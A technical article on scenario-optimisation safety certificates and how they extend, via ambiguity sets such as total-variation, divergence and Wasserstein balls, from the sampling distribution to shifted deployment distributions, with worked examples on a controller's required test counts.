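# Scenario safety bounds that hold for every sampling distribution in an ambiguity set

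## What a scenario bound guarantees, and where it relies on the sampling distribution

The scenario approach uses randomly sampled cases, called scenarios, to choose a design under uncertainty and certify it. An engineer who cannot list every condition a design will meet draws N conditions at random, finds a design that satisfies the safety requirement in all of them, and applies a theorem that bounds how often the design will fail in a new one. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, developed an early version for optimisation problems with uncertain constraints, and the method has since spread from control engineering to finance, prediction and machine learning. The uncertain quantity can be nearly anything that can be sampled, such as a day's electricity demand, a patient's heart trace, or a model of the environment in which an AI system will act.

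The theorem covers new cases from the nominal distribution P, which produced the scenarios. But a design often faces cases from a different distribution, for example in another season or factory, or on a real street after tests on simulated ones. Extensions of the theorem give a bound that holds for every distribution in some set around P. All of them reuse the bound for P alone.

### A fixed design with a clean record

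Suppose a user has a finished controller and a program that samples environment models from a distribution P. Each model fixes values the user does not know, such as friction or sensor delay, and a simulation shows whether the controller meets its safety requirement in that model. The controller passes in all 1,375 sampled models. The user wants to know how large its risk can still be, where risk is the probability, under P, that the controller violates the requirement in a new model. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, call this the violation probability and write it V(x) for a design x.

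If the risk were exactly ε, the controller would pass in any single model with probability 1−ε. The draws are independent, so it would pass in all N with probability (1−ε)^N, and a riskier controller would do so less often still. The user wants a clean record to be a rare accident for every controller whose risk exceeds ε, so the user picks a small number β and requires

(1−ε)^N ≤ β.

Solving for N gives N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1−ε)), which is close to ln(1/β)/ε when ε is small. With ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, the smallest N is 1,375. The clean record therefore certifies a risk of at most 1%.

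The confidence parameter β is the probability, over the draw of the scenarios, that the certificate is wrong. People easily misread it as the probability that this particular controller is unsafe, which nobody could compute without a prior over controllers. A safer reading is that if a million users each tested a controller with a risk above 1% on 1,375 fresh models, on average at most one of them would see a clean record and issue a false certificate. Reducing β takes relatively few extra scenarios because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. At ε = 1%, each further factor of ten adds about 229 scenarios. Halving ε, however, roughly doubles N.

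The rule also requires a controller that nobody has tuned on these 1,375 models. If the user adjusts the gains until every model passes, the tuning guarantees zero failures, and (1−ε)^N no longer gives the probability of that result.

### When the scenarios choose the design

Campi and Garatti solved the tuned case for convex problems. The design x consists of d adjustable numbers, called decision variables. Each scenario restricts x to a convex region, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The user chooses the design that minimizes a linear function of x while meeting the constraints from all N scenarios.

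A support constraint is a scenario whose removal changes the solution. A convex problem in d variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios N there are, so when N is large most scenarios are not support constraints. For example, finding the strip of smallest vertical width that contains a cloud of points in the plane means choosing a slope, a height and a width, so d = 3. Three of the points determine the strip, and removing any other point leaves it unchanged.

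Since so few scenarios pin the solution down, the rest work almost like a fresh test. The theorem that Campi and Garatti proved makes this precise:

P^N{V(x) > ε} ≤ Σ (i = 0 to d−1) C(N, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i).

Here P^N is the probability over the N independent draws, x is the solution those draws produce, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the lower tail of a binomial distribution, the probability of fewer than d successes in N independent trials, each with success probability ε. When d = 1, only the first term remains, and the bound is again (1−ε)^N.

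For some problems the bound is an equality. These are the fully supported ones, which have exactly d support constraints with probability one, and they leave no room for a better bound that uses only N, d and ε. The strip is such a problem. With 1,650 points, it contains at least 99% of the probability mass of P with confidence 1−10⁻⁵. (The best earlier bound, applied to the same strip, yields a "confidence" of −47.4.)

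Tuning costs scenarios. At a risk of 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, a problem with five decision variables takes 2,334 of them where a fixed design takes 1,375, according to the sample sizes that Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2017), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, computed. They also give an explicit formula that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(1/β) + √(2(d−1) ln(1/β)) + d − 1].

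For the same five variables it gives 2,833, which is more than necessary, but it shows that N grows in proportion to 1/ε and, for large d, roughly in proportion to d.

### Reading the risk off the solution

A bound based on the number of variables d is looser than necessary when a problem has hundreds of variables but only a few support constraints. *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2019) instead bases the bound on the complexity k of the solution, which the user counts after solving the problem. k is the number of scenarios that determine the solution or that it violates. Violated scenarios are included because a user may accept failure on some scenarios in exchange for a lower objective value.

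Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a paper on a software toolbox for the method, give the upper bound in its current form. For each k below N, let t be the only number between 0 and 1 that solves

(β/N) · Σ (i = k to N−1) C(i, k) t^(i−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k),

and set ε(k) = 1 − t, with ε(N) = 1. Then, with probability at least 1−β over the draw of the scenarios, the risk is at most ε(k) for whatever k the user observes. With N = 1,375 and β = 10⁻⁶ this works out to about 1.2% at k = 0 and 2.1% at k = 5. The first figure is slightly worse than the 1% for a fixed design with the same clean record. That is the cost of leaving k open until the data are in, since the bound has to hold whichever k turns up.

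The gain is clear when d is large. Garatti and Campi simulated a manufacturer who spreads production over 50 workplaces and wants to avoid running out of two resources whose use fluctuates. With 2,000 scenarios the solution had complexity 4, which at β = 10⁻⁶ put the risk between 0 and 1.4%. The binomial-tail bound with d = 50 would have given about 4.5% on the same data. When the manufacturer relaxed the constraints, production rose by 50%, the complexity rose to 46, and the interval for the risk moved to between 0.9% and 4.7%. The ratio of complexity to sample size, 46/2,000 or 2.3%, is well inside that interval, and *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) shows that the risk tends to this ratio as N grows.

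The lower ends of those intervals require an extra assumption, non-degeneracy, which excludes cases where scenarios accumulate at the solution so that several different subsets could reproduce it. The upper ends, which safety work mostly needs, hold without this assumption.

For a convex problem of moderate size, k is easy to count by removing the scenarios one at a time, solving again, and checking whether the solution changes. Counting is harder for other problems. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) states that the computation required typically grows exponentially with N, and *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that in non-convex problems even scenarios whose constraints are slack at the solution can help determine it. A user who cannot find the smallest determining set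 may use any irreducible one. The bound ε(k) never falls as k rises, so an overcount gives a weaker but still valid certificate.

*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to designs that must satisfy several criteria at once, each with its own set of scenarios, as when several agents agree on a plan and each brings private data. It bounds the risk of failing each criterion and the joint risk of failing any of them. Bounding the individual risks collectively rules out combinations of bad luck that separate bounds would have to allow, which makes the bound on the joint risk much tighter.

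*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) deals with a requirement that played no part in the design. For example, an engineer who designed a controller to be stable in every scenario may later want to know how often it is stable with a given margin. The engineer can use the same scenarios for this, by counting those that determine the design, adding those in which the controller misses the margin, and entering the total as k. In both papers, every scenario is drawn from one distribution P and every risk is measured under P.

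### The line in the proof that needs the same distribution

Theorems of this family hold "for any probability measure", and the literature calls them distribution-free. The bound is valid whatever P is, so the user need not know P, but the scenarios and the new case must still come from the same distribution.

The proof by Campi and Garatti for fully supported problems shows where the restriction enters. Sort all possible samples of N scenarios into groups, according to which d of them are the support constraints. There are C(N, d) groups, and they all have the same probability, because the draws are independent and identically distributed. Now take the group in which the first d scenarios are the support constraints, and hold those d fixed. They determine a solution, and that solution has some risk α. The sample belongs to the group only if the solution also satisfies the other N−d scenarios,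 which happens with probability

(1−α)^(N−d).

The risk α varies with the d scenarios that produced the solution. The probability that α is below a given value a must be a^d, because no other distribution makes the group probabilities add up to one for every sample size. Integrating over α from ε to 1 and multiplying by C(N, d) gives the binomial tail.

The displayed line uses α both as the probability that a future case violates the design, which is its definition, and as the probability that a sampled scenario does. These probabilities are equal only because future cases and scenarios share the distribution P. If future cases instead come from another distribution Q, under which the design has risk α′, the factor is still (1−α)^(N−d) because the scenarios still come from P, and α′ does not appear in the line. The derivation of (1−ε)^N for a fixed controller relies on the same assumption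 in its first step. The complexity-based bounds also rely on it. Garatti and Campi's proof contains the factor (1−v)^(N−k), where v is the risk, and they justify it by the independence of draws from P.

Schildbach and colleagues state the condition as an assumption that the scenarios and the actual uncertainty the design will face are independent and identically distributed. To use it, they add the actual uncertainty to the N scenarios as a new case and solve the problem again. The new case violates the old solution exactly when it becomes a support constraint of the enlarged problem. At most d of the N+1 cases can be support constraints, and all are equally likely to be among them, so the new case is one with probability at most d/(N+1). If the new case comes from Q, the N+1 cases are no longer interchangeable, and the argument no longer gives this bound.

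A certificate can greatly understate the risk in use when the deployment distribution differs from P. Suppose the controller fails only in models with a very long sensor delay, and P gives such models a probability of 0.05%. The controller will pass in all 1,375 sampled models about half the time. The certified bound of 1% is then correct under P, where the risk is only 0.05%. But if one deployment site in ten has the long delay, the risk in use is 10%.

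### Nominal distribution, deployment distribution and ambiguity set

The user draws the scenarios from the nominal distribution P, while the deployment distribution Q governs the cases that the design meets in use. Campi and Garatti note that P is sometimes the real probability of each case and at other times only expresses the relative importance that someone attaches to it. When the scenarios are sampled environment models, the second reading is often the accurate one. The 1% is then a share of the total weight that the modeller assigned to the cases, and it is a failure rate only if Q follows the same weights.

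An ambiguity set is the set of distributions for which the certificate must hold. V_Q(x) is the risk of the design x when cases come from Q. The plain scenario bound limits the probability that V_P(x) exceeds ε. The stronger certificate requires that, with probability at least 1−β over the draw of the scenarios from P, V_Q(x) ≤ ε for every Q in the set. The set usually consists of all distributions within some distance of a centre, and the choice of distance determines which changes count as small. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) calls the risk under a nearby second distribution the out-of-distribution risk and bounds it using an "adversarial complexity", a version of k for scenarios that an adversary may shift.

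The term "ambiguity set" comes from distributionally robust optimisation, where its use is slightly different. As Garatti and Campi describe it, researchers in that field build the set from data so that it contains P with a known probability, and more data can shrink it. But if the set has to contain Q, its size must be justified by information from outside the sample, because the distance from P to Q cannot be determined from draws from P, however many there are. β does not cover the possibility that the set is too small.

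Using an ambiguity set also makes the method less general. Scenario theory treats the space of possible cases as a bare set, with no notion of closeness between cases, and the user does not have to describe it. Garatti and Campi cite work on defibrillators in which each case is the heart trace of a patient in cardiac arrest, and they warn that shaping an ambiguity set is prohibitively difficult when the space of cases is that complex. Environment models for an AI system are not much simpler, so the warning applies to them too.

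The user with the controller needs a risk of at most 5% under every distribution in the ambiguity set, with β = 10⁻⁶. If P were the true distribution, 270 passes would be enough, since 0.95^270 is just under 10⁻⁶. The user has 1,375 passes, which certify a risk of at most 1% under P. The additional 1,105 runs lower the certified risk under P from 5% to 1%, which leaves a margin for other distributions. How large an ambiguity set that margin can cover depends on how the user measures the difference between two distributions.

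## Choosing the centre of the ambiguity set and the distance that defines it

An ambiguity set can range from a single known distribution to all distributions on the possible cases. Rahimian and Mehrotra note in their review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the first extreme gives ordinary stochastic optimisation and the second gives robust optimisation, where the design has to work in every case. For the user with the controller, the first extreme gives the plain scenario bound. At the second, a single failing environment model would rule out any certified risk below 100%, since some distribution in the set puts all its weight on that model. A useful set has to exclude such distributions. Which ones it can safely exclude depends on why the deployment distribution Q might differ from the one the user sampled from.

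### What separates the sample from deployment

Suppose the user has measured friction and sensor delay at N factories and will install the controller at other factories from the same population. The measurements then come from the right distribution, and the only error comes from having too few of them. If the environment models come from a simulator instead, the user can draw as many as the computer allows, and the error comes from the difference between the simulator and reality. A third source of error is change after deployment, when sensors age or the controller is installed in a kind of factory that nobody anticipated.

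Nemmour, Schölkopf and Zhu (2021), in *Distributional Robustness Regularized Scenario Optimization with Application to Model Predictive Control*, distinguish the problem of small datasets from that of distribution shift, which covers both the simulator gap and later change. They note that a real system inevitably differs from its mathematical model, so a design can perform poorly in use however large the dataset. They say earlier work had mostly addressed small datasets.

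The gaps can also be nested. If a modeller fitted the simulator to 40 measured factories, part of the simulator's error comes from having only 40, and drawing another million models from the simulator does not reduce that part.

### A ball around the generator or a ball around the data

Most ambiguity sets are balls of some radius r. In scenario work, the centre is usually the distribution P that generates the scenarios. In data-driven distributionally robust optimisation, it is usually the empirical distribution P̂, which gives weight 1/N to each of N data points. The two balls can protect against different things even if they have the same formula and radius.

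When the ball is centred on P, more scenarios lower the certified risk under P but do not change the radius. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* uses such a ball, with a Wasserstein budget that the user sets in advance. So does *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026), which bounds the probability that a system's trajectory leaves a set computed from sampled trajectories. Its guarantee under shift has an extra term that depends on the ratio of the Wasserstein radius to the distance by which the sampled trajectories may deviate, and a larger sample does not change that ratio.

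With the ball around P̂, the sample size sets the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use the ball as a confidence set for the distribution that produced the data. They assume that this distribution has light tails. Once N is large enough, the ball contains it with probability at least 1−β if the radius is

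r_N = [ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N)]^(1/max(m, 2)).

Here m is the number of components of the uncertain quantity, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on the distribution's tails. The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula. The radius tends to zero as N grows, but slowly when m is large. With six uncertain parameters, halving the radius takes 64 times as much data, so a user with 1,375 measured factories would need 88,000. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find this radius too cautious in practice and recommend calibrating it on the data.

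When data are scarce, the plain scenario bound requires less than a ball around the data, since its sample size does not depend on m and it needs no light-tail assumption. But the ball's guarantee applies across designs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the worst-case cost over a calibrated ball bounds the true cost for all admissible loss functions at once. The user can therefore tune the design on the data as much as they like, without counting decision variables or support constraints.

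For some other distances, the bound shrinks faster as N grows. Nemmour and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions by averaging a class of smooth functions under each. With a Gaussian kernel, a known bound puts the true distribution within √(1/N) + √(2 ln(1/β)/N) of the empirical distribution, with probability at least 1−β and for any m. At N = 1,375 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.17. However, a pass/fail result is not a smooth function of the environment, so the user must first bound it from above by a function that is.

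None of these shrinking radii allows for a change in the distribution after the data were collected. A user who relies on r_N for protection against next year's conditions has less protection the more data they have. To cover both sampling error and later change with one ball around the data, the user can add the two radii. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if P lies within r_N of the data and Q lies within r of P, then Q lies within r_N + r of the data. More data brings the sum down towards r but never below it.

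### Three small changes to one distribution

The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of centre, as a simple example shows. Let P be a distribution of sensor delays: 10 ms with probability 90% and 50 ms with probability 10%. We compare P with three other distributions. A reweighted distribution has the same two delays, but with probabilities 80% and 20%. A shifted distribution keeps P's probabilities but replaces 50 ms with 52 ms. A moment-matched distribution has delays of 2 ms and 26 ms with equal probability, which gives it the same mean and standard deviation as P.

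| Distance from P | Reweighted | Shifted | Moment-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler, KL(Q‖P) | 0.044 | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-square | 0.111 | infinite | infinite |
| Type-1 Wasserstein | 4 ms | 0.2 ms | 12.8 ms |
| Type-2 Wasserstein | 12.6 ms | 0.63 ms | 13.9 ms |
| Type-∞ Wasserstein | 40 ms | 2 ms | 24 ms |
| Prohorov, delays in seconds | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
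| Mean and standard deviation (P: 14 and 12 ms) | 18 and 16 ms | 14.2 and 12.6 ms | 14 and 12 ms |

Different distances rank these two distributions differently. The shifted distribution is infinitely far from P in Kullback-Leibler divergence and the reweighted one is close, but the shifted one is much closer in any Wasserstein distance. An engineer would probably call a 2 ms error in one delay trivial and a doubling of the long delays serious, unless their controller fails at exactly 51 ms.

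### Total variation and the divergences

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event B:

TV(Q, P) = max over B of |Q(B) − P(B)| = ½ Σ |Q(z) − P(z)|,

where the sum runs over the possible cases z. For the reweighted distribution it is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the chi-square divergence sums squared differences:

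KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) ln[Q(z)/P(z)],

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ [Q(z) − P(z)]² / P(z).

For the reweighted distribution these give 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044 and 0.01/0.9 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.111.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in a survey also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write all three as Σ P(z) φ(Q(z)/P(z)), where φ is a convex function that is zero when the ratio is 1. A case that P makes impossible contributes Q(z) times the slope of φ at very large ratios. For total variation, φ(s) is ½|s − 1| and the slope is ½, so the contribution is finite. For Kullback-Leibler and chi-square, the slope grows without limit, so a single impossible case with any positive probability under Q makes the divergence infinite. The shifted distribution has an infinite entry in the table because it includes a delay of 52 ms, which P makes impossible.

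A Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball around P therefore contains only distributions that redistribute probability among cases P could have produced. If the simulator never generates a jammed sensor, no distribution in the ball assigns jammed sensors any probability, whatever the radius. If the simulator draws delays from a continuous range, the ball also excludes, at any radius, a factory where every sensor has a delay of exactly 23 ms, even though 23 ms is an ordinary value.

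The two divergences also differ in how they treat rare cases. In the earlier example, long delays went from 0.05% under P to 10% in deployment. That change has a total variation distance of 0.0995, almost the same as the rise from 10% to 20% in the toy case. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.44, ten times as large as in the toy case, and its chi-square divergence is 19.8, about 180 times as large. A user who picks a small chi-square ball is in effect assuming that no rare case becomes many times more common in deployment, which is often in doubt in safety problems.

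A ball defined by KL(Q‖P̂) around the empirical distribution P̂ contains only reweightings of the N data points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that the ball contains a continuous true distribution with probability zero, because such a distribution gives each data point probability zero. Nemmour and colleagues observe that requiring a design to pass in every scenario is the same as requiring it to pass under every reweighting of the scenarios. A controller that passed in all 1,375 models therefore has zero risk under every distribution in the ball, whatever the radius, but that zero should not be reported as its risk in use.

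If the arguments are swapped, so that the ball is defined by KL(P‖Q) ≤ r, Q may put up to 1 − e^(−r) of its probability on cases that P excludes, which is 9.5% at r = 0.1. But Q must now give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P. Kuhn and colleagues call this ball the likelihood ambiguity set. When it is centred on the data, it still excludes any continuous true distribution, because such a distribution gives the data points zero probability.

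The total variation ball allows large changes to a small share of cases. With r = 0.1, it contains every mixture of 90% P and 10% of any other distribution, including one with jammed sensors or failures nobody has named. In robust statistics, this mixture is called Huber's contamination model. But the ball can exclude small changes that affect every case. If every delay rises by 0.1 ms, P and Q have no outcome in common, and their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that most of the literature uses a restricted total variation set, which excludes every distribution that includes cases impossible under P. A user who wants protection against new cases should check which version a theorem covers.

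All three distances work from probabilities alone, so they keep the generality of scenario theory.

### Wasserstein and Prohorov distances

To measure how far cases move, the user has to pair them. A coupling is a joint distribution of two random cases, ξ from P and ξ′ from Q, that leaves their individual distributions unchanged. It says which nominal cases turn into which deployment cases, and in what proportion. With a distance d(ξ, ξ′) between cases, the type-p Wasserstein distance is

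W_p(Q, P) = [min over couplings of E d(ξ, ξ′)^p]^(1/p).

For the shifted distribution, the best coupling leaves the 10 ms cases in place and moves 10% of the probability by 2 ms, so W₁ = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 ms. For the reweighted distribution, it moves 10% of the probability by 40 ms, so W₁ = 4 ms. The type-2 distance squares the moves before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives √(0.1 × 1,600) = 12.6 ms for the reweighted distribution. As p tends to infinity, the distance approaches the length of the longest move, regardless of how much probability moves that far.

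The type determines how far the set allows a small fraction of cases to move. With r = 4 ms, a type-1 ball allows 1% of the cases to move by 400 ms, or 0.1% to move by four seconds. A type-2 ball allows that 1% to move by only 40 ms. A type-∞ ball allows every case to move, but by at most 4 ms. W_p never decreases as p increases, so at equal radius the higher type gives the smaller set.

Unlike a Kullback-Leibler ball, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give probability to new cases near those in the support of its centre. A Wasserstein ball centred on the empirical distribution contains both continuous and discrete distributions, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn can use it as a confidence set.

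They also give an example that matters for pass/fail requirements. Let P put all its probability on the value 0, and let the cost be 0 at that value and 1 at any value above it. The expected cost under P is 0, but the distribution concentrated at any r > 0 lies within Wasserstein distance r of P, so the worst-case expected cost over a ball of any positive radius is 1. A small Wasserstein distance guarantees similar averages for functions with limited slope, but the indicator of a failure jumps from 0 to 1. Scenario certificates for these balls therefore test a neighbourhood of each scenario as well as the scenario itself.

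These benefits require the user to make a choice that the divergences do not. When cases differ in friction as well as delay, the user has to decide what difference in friction counts as much in d as a one-millisecond difference in delay. Rescaling either quantity changes the ball.

The Prohorov distance (Lévy-Prokhorov in Kuhn and colleagues' survey) puts a single number on two kinds of change. It is

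LP(Q, P) = the smallest r for which some coupling has Prob[d(ξ, ξ′) > r] ≤ r.

A ball of radius r contains Q if at least a share 1−r of the cases moves by no more than r, however far the rest move. When a single lump of probability moves, as in the shifted and reweighted distributions, the distance is the smaller of the lump's size and the length of its move. If delays are measured in seconds, this distance is 0.002 for the shifted distribution and 0.04 for the reweighted one. In milliseconds it is 0.1 for both, because the lump's size is then the smaller number. Since r limits both a probability and a length, the choice of units is part of the assumption. Setting separate tolerances for the probability and the length avoids this problem.

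Kuhn and colleagues show that total variation fits the same scheme because it is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that ξ and ξ′ differ. It measures how much probability mass moves, regardless of distance, whereas the type-∞ distance measures the farthest that any mass moves, however small the amount.

### Moment sets

A moment set drops the ball and lists what the user knows about averages. In its best-known form it contains every distribution with a given mean μ and variance σ²:

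{Q : E_Q[ξ] = μ and E_Q[(ξ − μ)²] = σ²}.

When ξ has several components, μ becomes a vector and a covariance matrix replaces σ². For the delays, μ = 14 ms and σ = 12 ms, and the moment-matched distribution belongs to the set even though it shares no outcomes with P. The shifted distribution barely differs from P, but the set excludes it because the moments must match exactly and its mean is 14.2 ms.

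The usual remedy is to let the moments vary. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version by Delage and Ye that limits the squared shift of the mean to γ₁ times the old variance, and the mean squared deviation from the old mean to γ₂ times the old variance. For the reweighted distribution, the two ratios are 16/144 = 0.11 and 272/144 = 1.89, so a set with γ₁ = 0.12 and γ₂ = 1.9 includes it. The moment-matched distribution is in the set for any γ₁ ≥ 0 and γ₂ ≥ 1.

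With enough data, the user can estimate the moments as closely as needed, but the set never shrinks to a single distribution, because very different distributions share the same moments. Kuhn and colleagues note that such sets always include implausible distributions that ample historical data could rule out, and that this drawback prompted the move to balls. But with a moment set, the user has to justify only a few averages, which could come from a specification sheet.

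A result of Gelbrich links the moment sets to the type-2 Wasserstein ball. For a single uncertain number, he showed that

W₂(Q, P) ≥ √[(μ_Q − μ_P)² + (σ_Q − σ_P)²].

The right-hand side is 5.7 ms for the reweighted distribution, where the true W₂ is 12.6 ms, and zero for the moment-matched one, where the true W₂ is 13.9 ms. Comparing means and standard deviations can therefore prove that Q lies outside a type-2 ball, but not that it lies inside.

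### Matching the set to the gap

A description such as "the simulator differs from reality" is too vague to determine the ambiguity set. It may mean that the simulator gets frequencies wrong, that every case is slightly off, or that some cases are missing altogether, and each of these calls for a different set. The table assumes that the user knows which applies. If several apply, the set has to allow for all of them. A ball that fits only the most familiar one gives a bound that holds for the distributions in the ball, but not necessarily for the real one.

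| Gap | Centre | Suitable set | Distributions it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few data, no change expected | The data | Wasserstein ball whose radius shrinks with N (the plain scenario bound needs no set) | Later changes larger than the radius |
| Simulator or past data have the right cases in the wrong proportions | P | Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball | Any with cases impossible under P |
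| A small share of deployment cases may be entirely new | P | Unrestricted total variation ball | Slight shifts that affect most cases |
| Simulator is slightly wrong in every case | P | Type-∞ Wasserstein ball | Any with even a few large errors |
| Errors or later drift are small on average, with rare large ones | P | Type-1 or type-2 Wasserstein ball | Frequent large moves |
| Most cases drift a little and a few may be anything | P | Prohorov ball | Large moves in more than a share r of cases |
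| Only averages of the deployment conditions are known | None; stated moments | Moment set, with tolerances if the moments are estimates | Any with moments outside the stated limits |

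## Divergence and total-variation balls: a stricter risk level and more samples

Total variation and the divergences compare distributions using only the probabilities they assign, so certificates for these balls are simple. The user still tests the controller on scenarios from P, but against a stricter risk limit, known as the perturbed risk level and written ε′ here. A controller that meets ε′ under P also meets the original limit under every distribution in the ball.

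### Reducing two distributions to two numbers

For a fixed controller, let B be the set of cases in which it fails. Its risk is p = P(B) under the nominal distribution P and q = Q(B) under a deployment distribution Q. The user wants to know the largest value of q over all Q in the ball.

Take a divergence of the form D(Q, P) = Σ P(z) φ(Q(z)/P(z)), with φ convex. Among the failing cases, the ratio Q(z)/P(z) has the average q/p, if each case counts in proportion to its probability under P. Because φ is convex, the average of φ over these cases is at least φ(q/p). The same argument applies to the passing cases, where the average ratio is (1−q)/(1−p). Adding the two parts gives

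D(Q, P) ≥ p·φ(q/p) + (1−p)·φ((1−q)/(1−p)).

The right-hand side depends only on p and q. It is the divergence between two biased coins that land on "failure" with probabilities q and p, respectively. If it exceeds r, no distribution with risk q lies in the ball.

If the number is at most r, such a distribution exists. Multiplying the probability of every failing case by q/p and that of every passing case by (1−q)/(1−p) produces one, and the inequality becomes an equality. With p = 1% and q = 5%, every failing case becomes five times as likely and every passing case about 0.96 times as likely. So the worst case over the ball depends only on p and r, not on the number of uncertain parameters, the shape of B or the details of P.

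For total variation the upper bound follows directly from the definition, since no event can differ in probability by more than r. For Kullback-Leibler, the coin divergence is

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln[(1−q)/(1−p)].

For chi-square it simplifies to (q−p)²/[p(1−p)]. A fourth kind of set limits the density ratio directly by requiring Q(z)/P(z) ≤ M for every case, so no kind of case becomes more than M times as common in deployment.

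| Set | Worst-case risk q, given p | Perturbed risk level ε′ for a target ε |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ r | p + r | ε − r |
| KL(Q‖P) ≤ r | Largest q with kl(q‖p) ≤ r | Smallest p with kl(ε‖p) ≤ r |
| Chi-square ≤ r | p + √(r·p(1−p)) | [2ε + r − √(r² + 4rε(1−ε))] / (2 + 2r) |
| Density ratio ≤ M | M·p | ε/M |

(Each worst-case risk stops at 100%.) The Kullback-Leibler level has no simple formula, but a few steps of bisection find it.

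In every row the worst-case risk rises with p, so an upper bound on p is enough, and a scenario certificate provides one. The user replaces ε with ε′ in the sample-size rule, which becomes (1−ε′)^N ≤ β for a fixed controller with no observed violations. For a design tuned on the scenarios, ε′ goes into the binomial tail. The step from p to q is deterministic, so whenever the bound on p is correct, the bound on q holds for all distributions in the ball at once. The confidence parameter therefore stays the same.

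### What the 1,375 passes cover

The user's 1,375 passes certify p ≤ 1%, and the target is 5%. The break-even radius is the one at which p = 1% leads to a worst case of exactly 5%:

- Total variation: 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.
- Kullback-Leibler: 0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.041.
- Chi-square: 0.04²/(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.16.
- Density ratio: 0.05/0.01 = 5.

The order of the arguments in the Kullback-Leibler divergence matters. If the ball limits KL(P‖Q), the condition becomes kl(p‖q) ≤ r, and the break-even radius drops from 0.041 to 0.025. At a radius of 0.051 or more, Q can place 5% of its probability on cases outside P alone, so no number of passes certifies the target.

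The same conversion works for a bound computed from the solution's complexity. If the user had tuned the controller on the 1,375 models and found a complexity of 5, the certified risk would be about 2.1%. The break-even radii would fall to roughly 0.029 for total variation, 0.015 for Kullback-Leibler and 0.04 for chi-square. Doubling the certified risk shrinks the total-variation radius by only a quarter, but the other two by more than half.

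### How the number of passes grows with the radius

A larger ball requires the user to certify a smaller risk under P. The next table gives the number of consecutive passes a fixed controller needs for a 5% target at β = 10⁻⁶.

| Radius r | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 339 | 547 | 421 |
| 0.05 | None suffices | 1,699 | 711 |
| 0.1 | None suffices | 5,134 | 1,017 |
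| 1 | None suffices | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 6,047 |

With a total variation ball of radius 0.049, the user needs 13,809 passes. At 0.05 the perturbed risk level is zero, which no finite test can certify. If any failing case exists, the ball then contains a mixture of 95% P and 5% of that case. Restricting the ball to cases that P can produce does not help, because sampling can never show that p is exactly zero, and if p is positive, however small, some Q in the restricted ball still adds r to it.

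A Kullback-Leibler ball has no such limit, but the required number of passes soon grows exponentially with the radius. Raising the failure probability from p under P to 5% under Q uses about 0.05 × ln(0.05/p) of the radius. This amount grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so a rare failure can become far more common with a small increase in the radius. At a radius of 1, an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ under P can have a probability of 5% under Q. Once the radius is well above the target, each increase of 0.115 multiplies the required number of passes by ten.

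The chi-square divergence penalizes the square of the density ratio, so the number of passes grows far more slowly with the radius r. For large r, ε′ is close to ε²/r, and the number of passes is roughly proportional to r. With a limit M on the density ratio, it is roughly proportional to M.

A radius of 0.1 means something different in each column of this table, so the entries in a row are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison fixes a shift and computes how many passes are needed to protect against it, using the smallest set of each kind that includes the shift. The next table does this for two shifts in the frequency of the long sensor delays from the earlier examples, one from 10% to 20% and the other from 0.05% to 10%.

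| Set just large enough to include the shift | 10% to 20% | 0.05% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | None suffices | None suffices |
| Kullback-Leibler | 1,485 | About 4.4 million |
| Chi-square | 1,082 | About 110,000 |
| Density ratio | 546 | 55,256 |

The density-ratio set requires the fewest passes in both columns, but it also requires the strongest assumption. Setting M = 2 assumes that no kind of environment model, including kinds nobody has thought to list, is more than twice as common in deployment. The other sets require more passes because they allow some rare cases to become more than twice as common.

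Running more tests takes more computing time, and the controller also has to be safe enough to pass them. A controller with a true risk of 0.1% under P has a 76% chance of passing 270 tests in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 5,134. The user could compensate by allowing a few failures and running more tests. But if the perturbed risk level is below the controller's true risk, no number of tests will certify that level, and the user has to redesign the controller, which usually reduces its performance.

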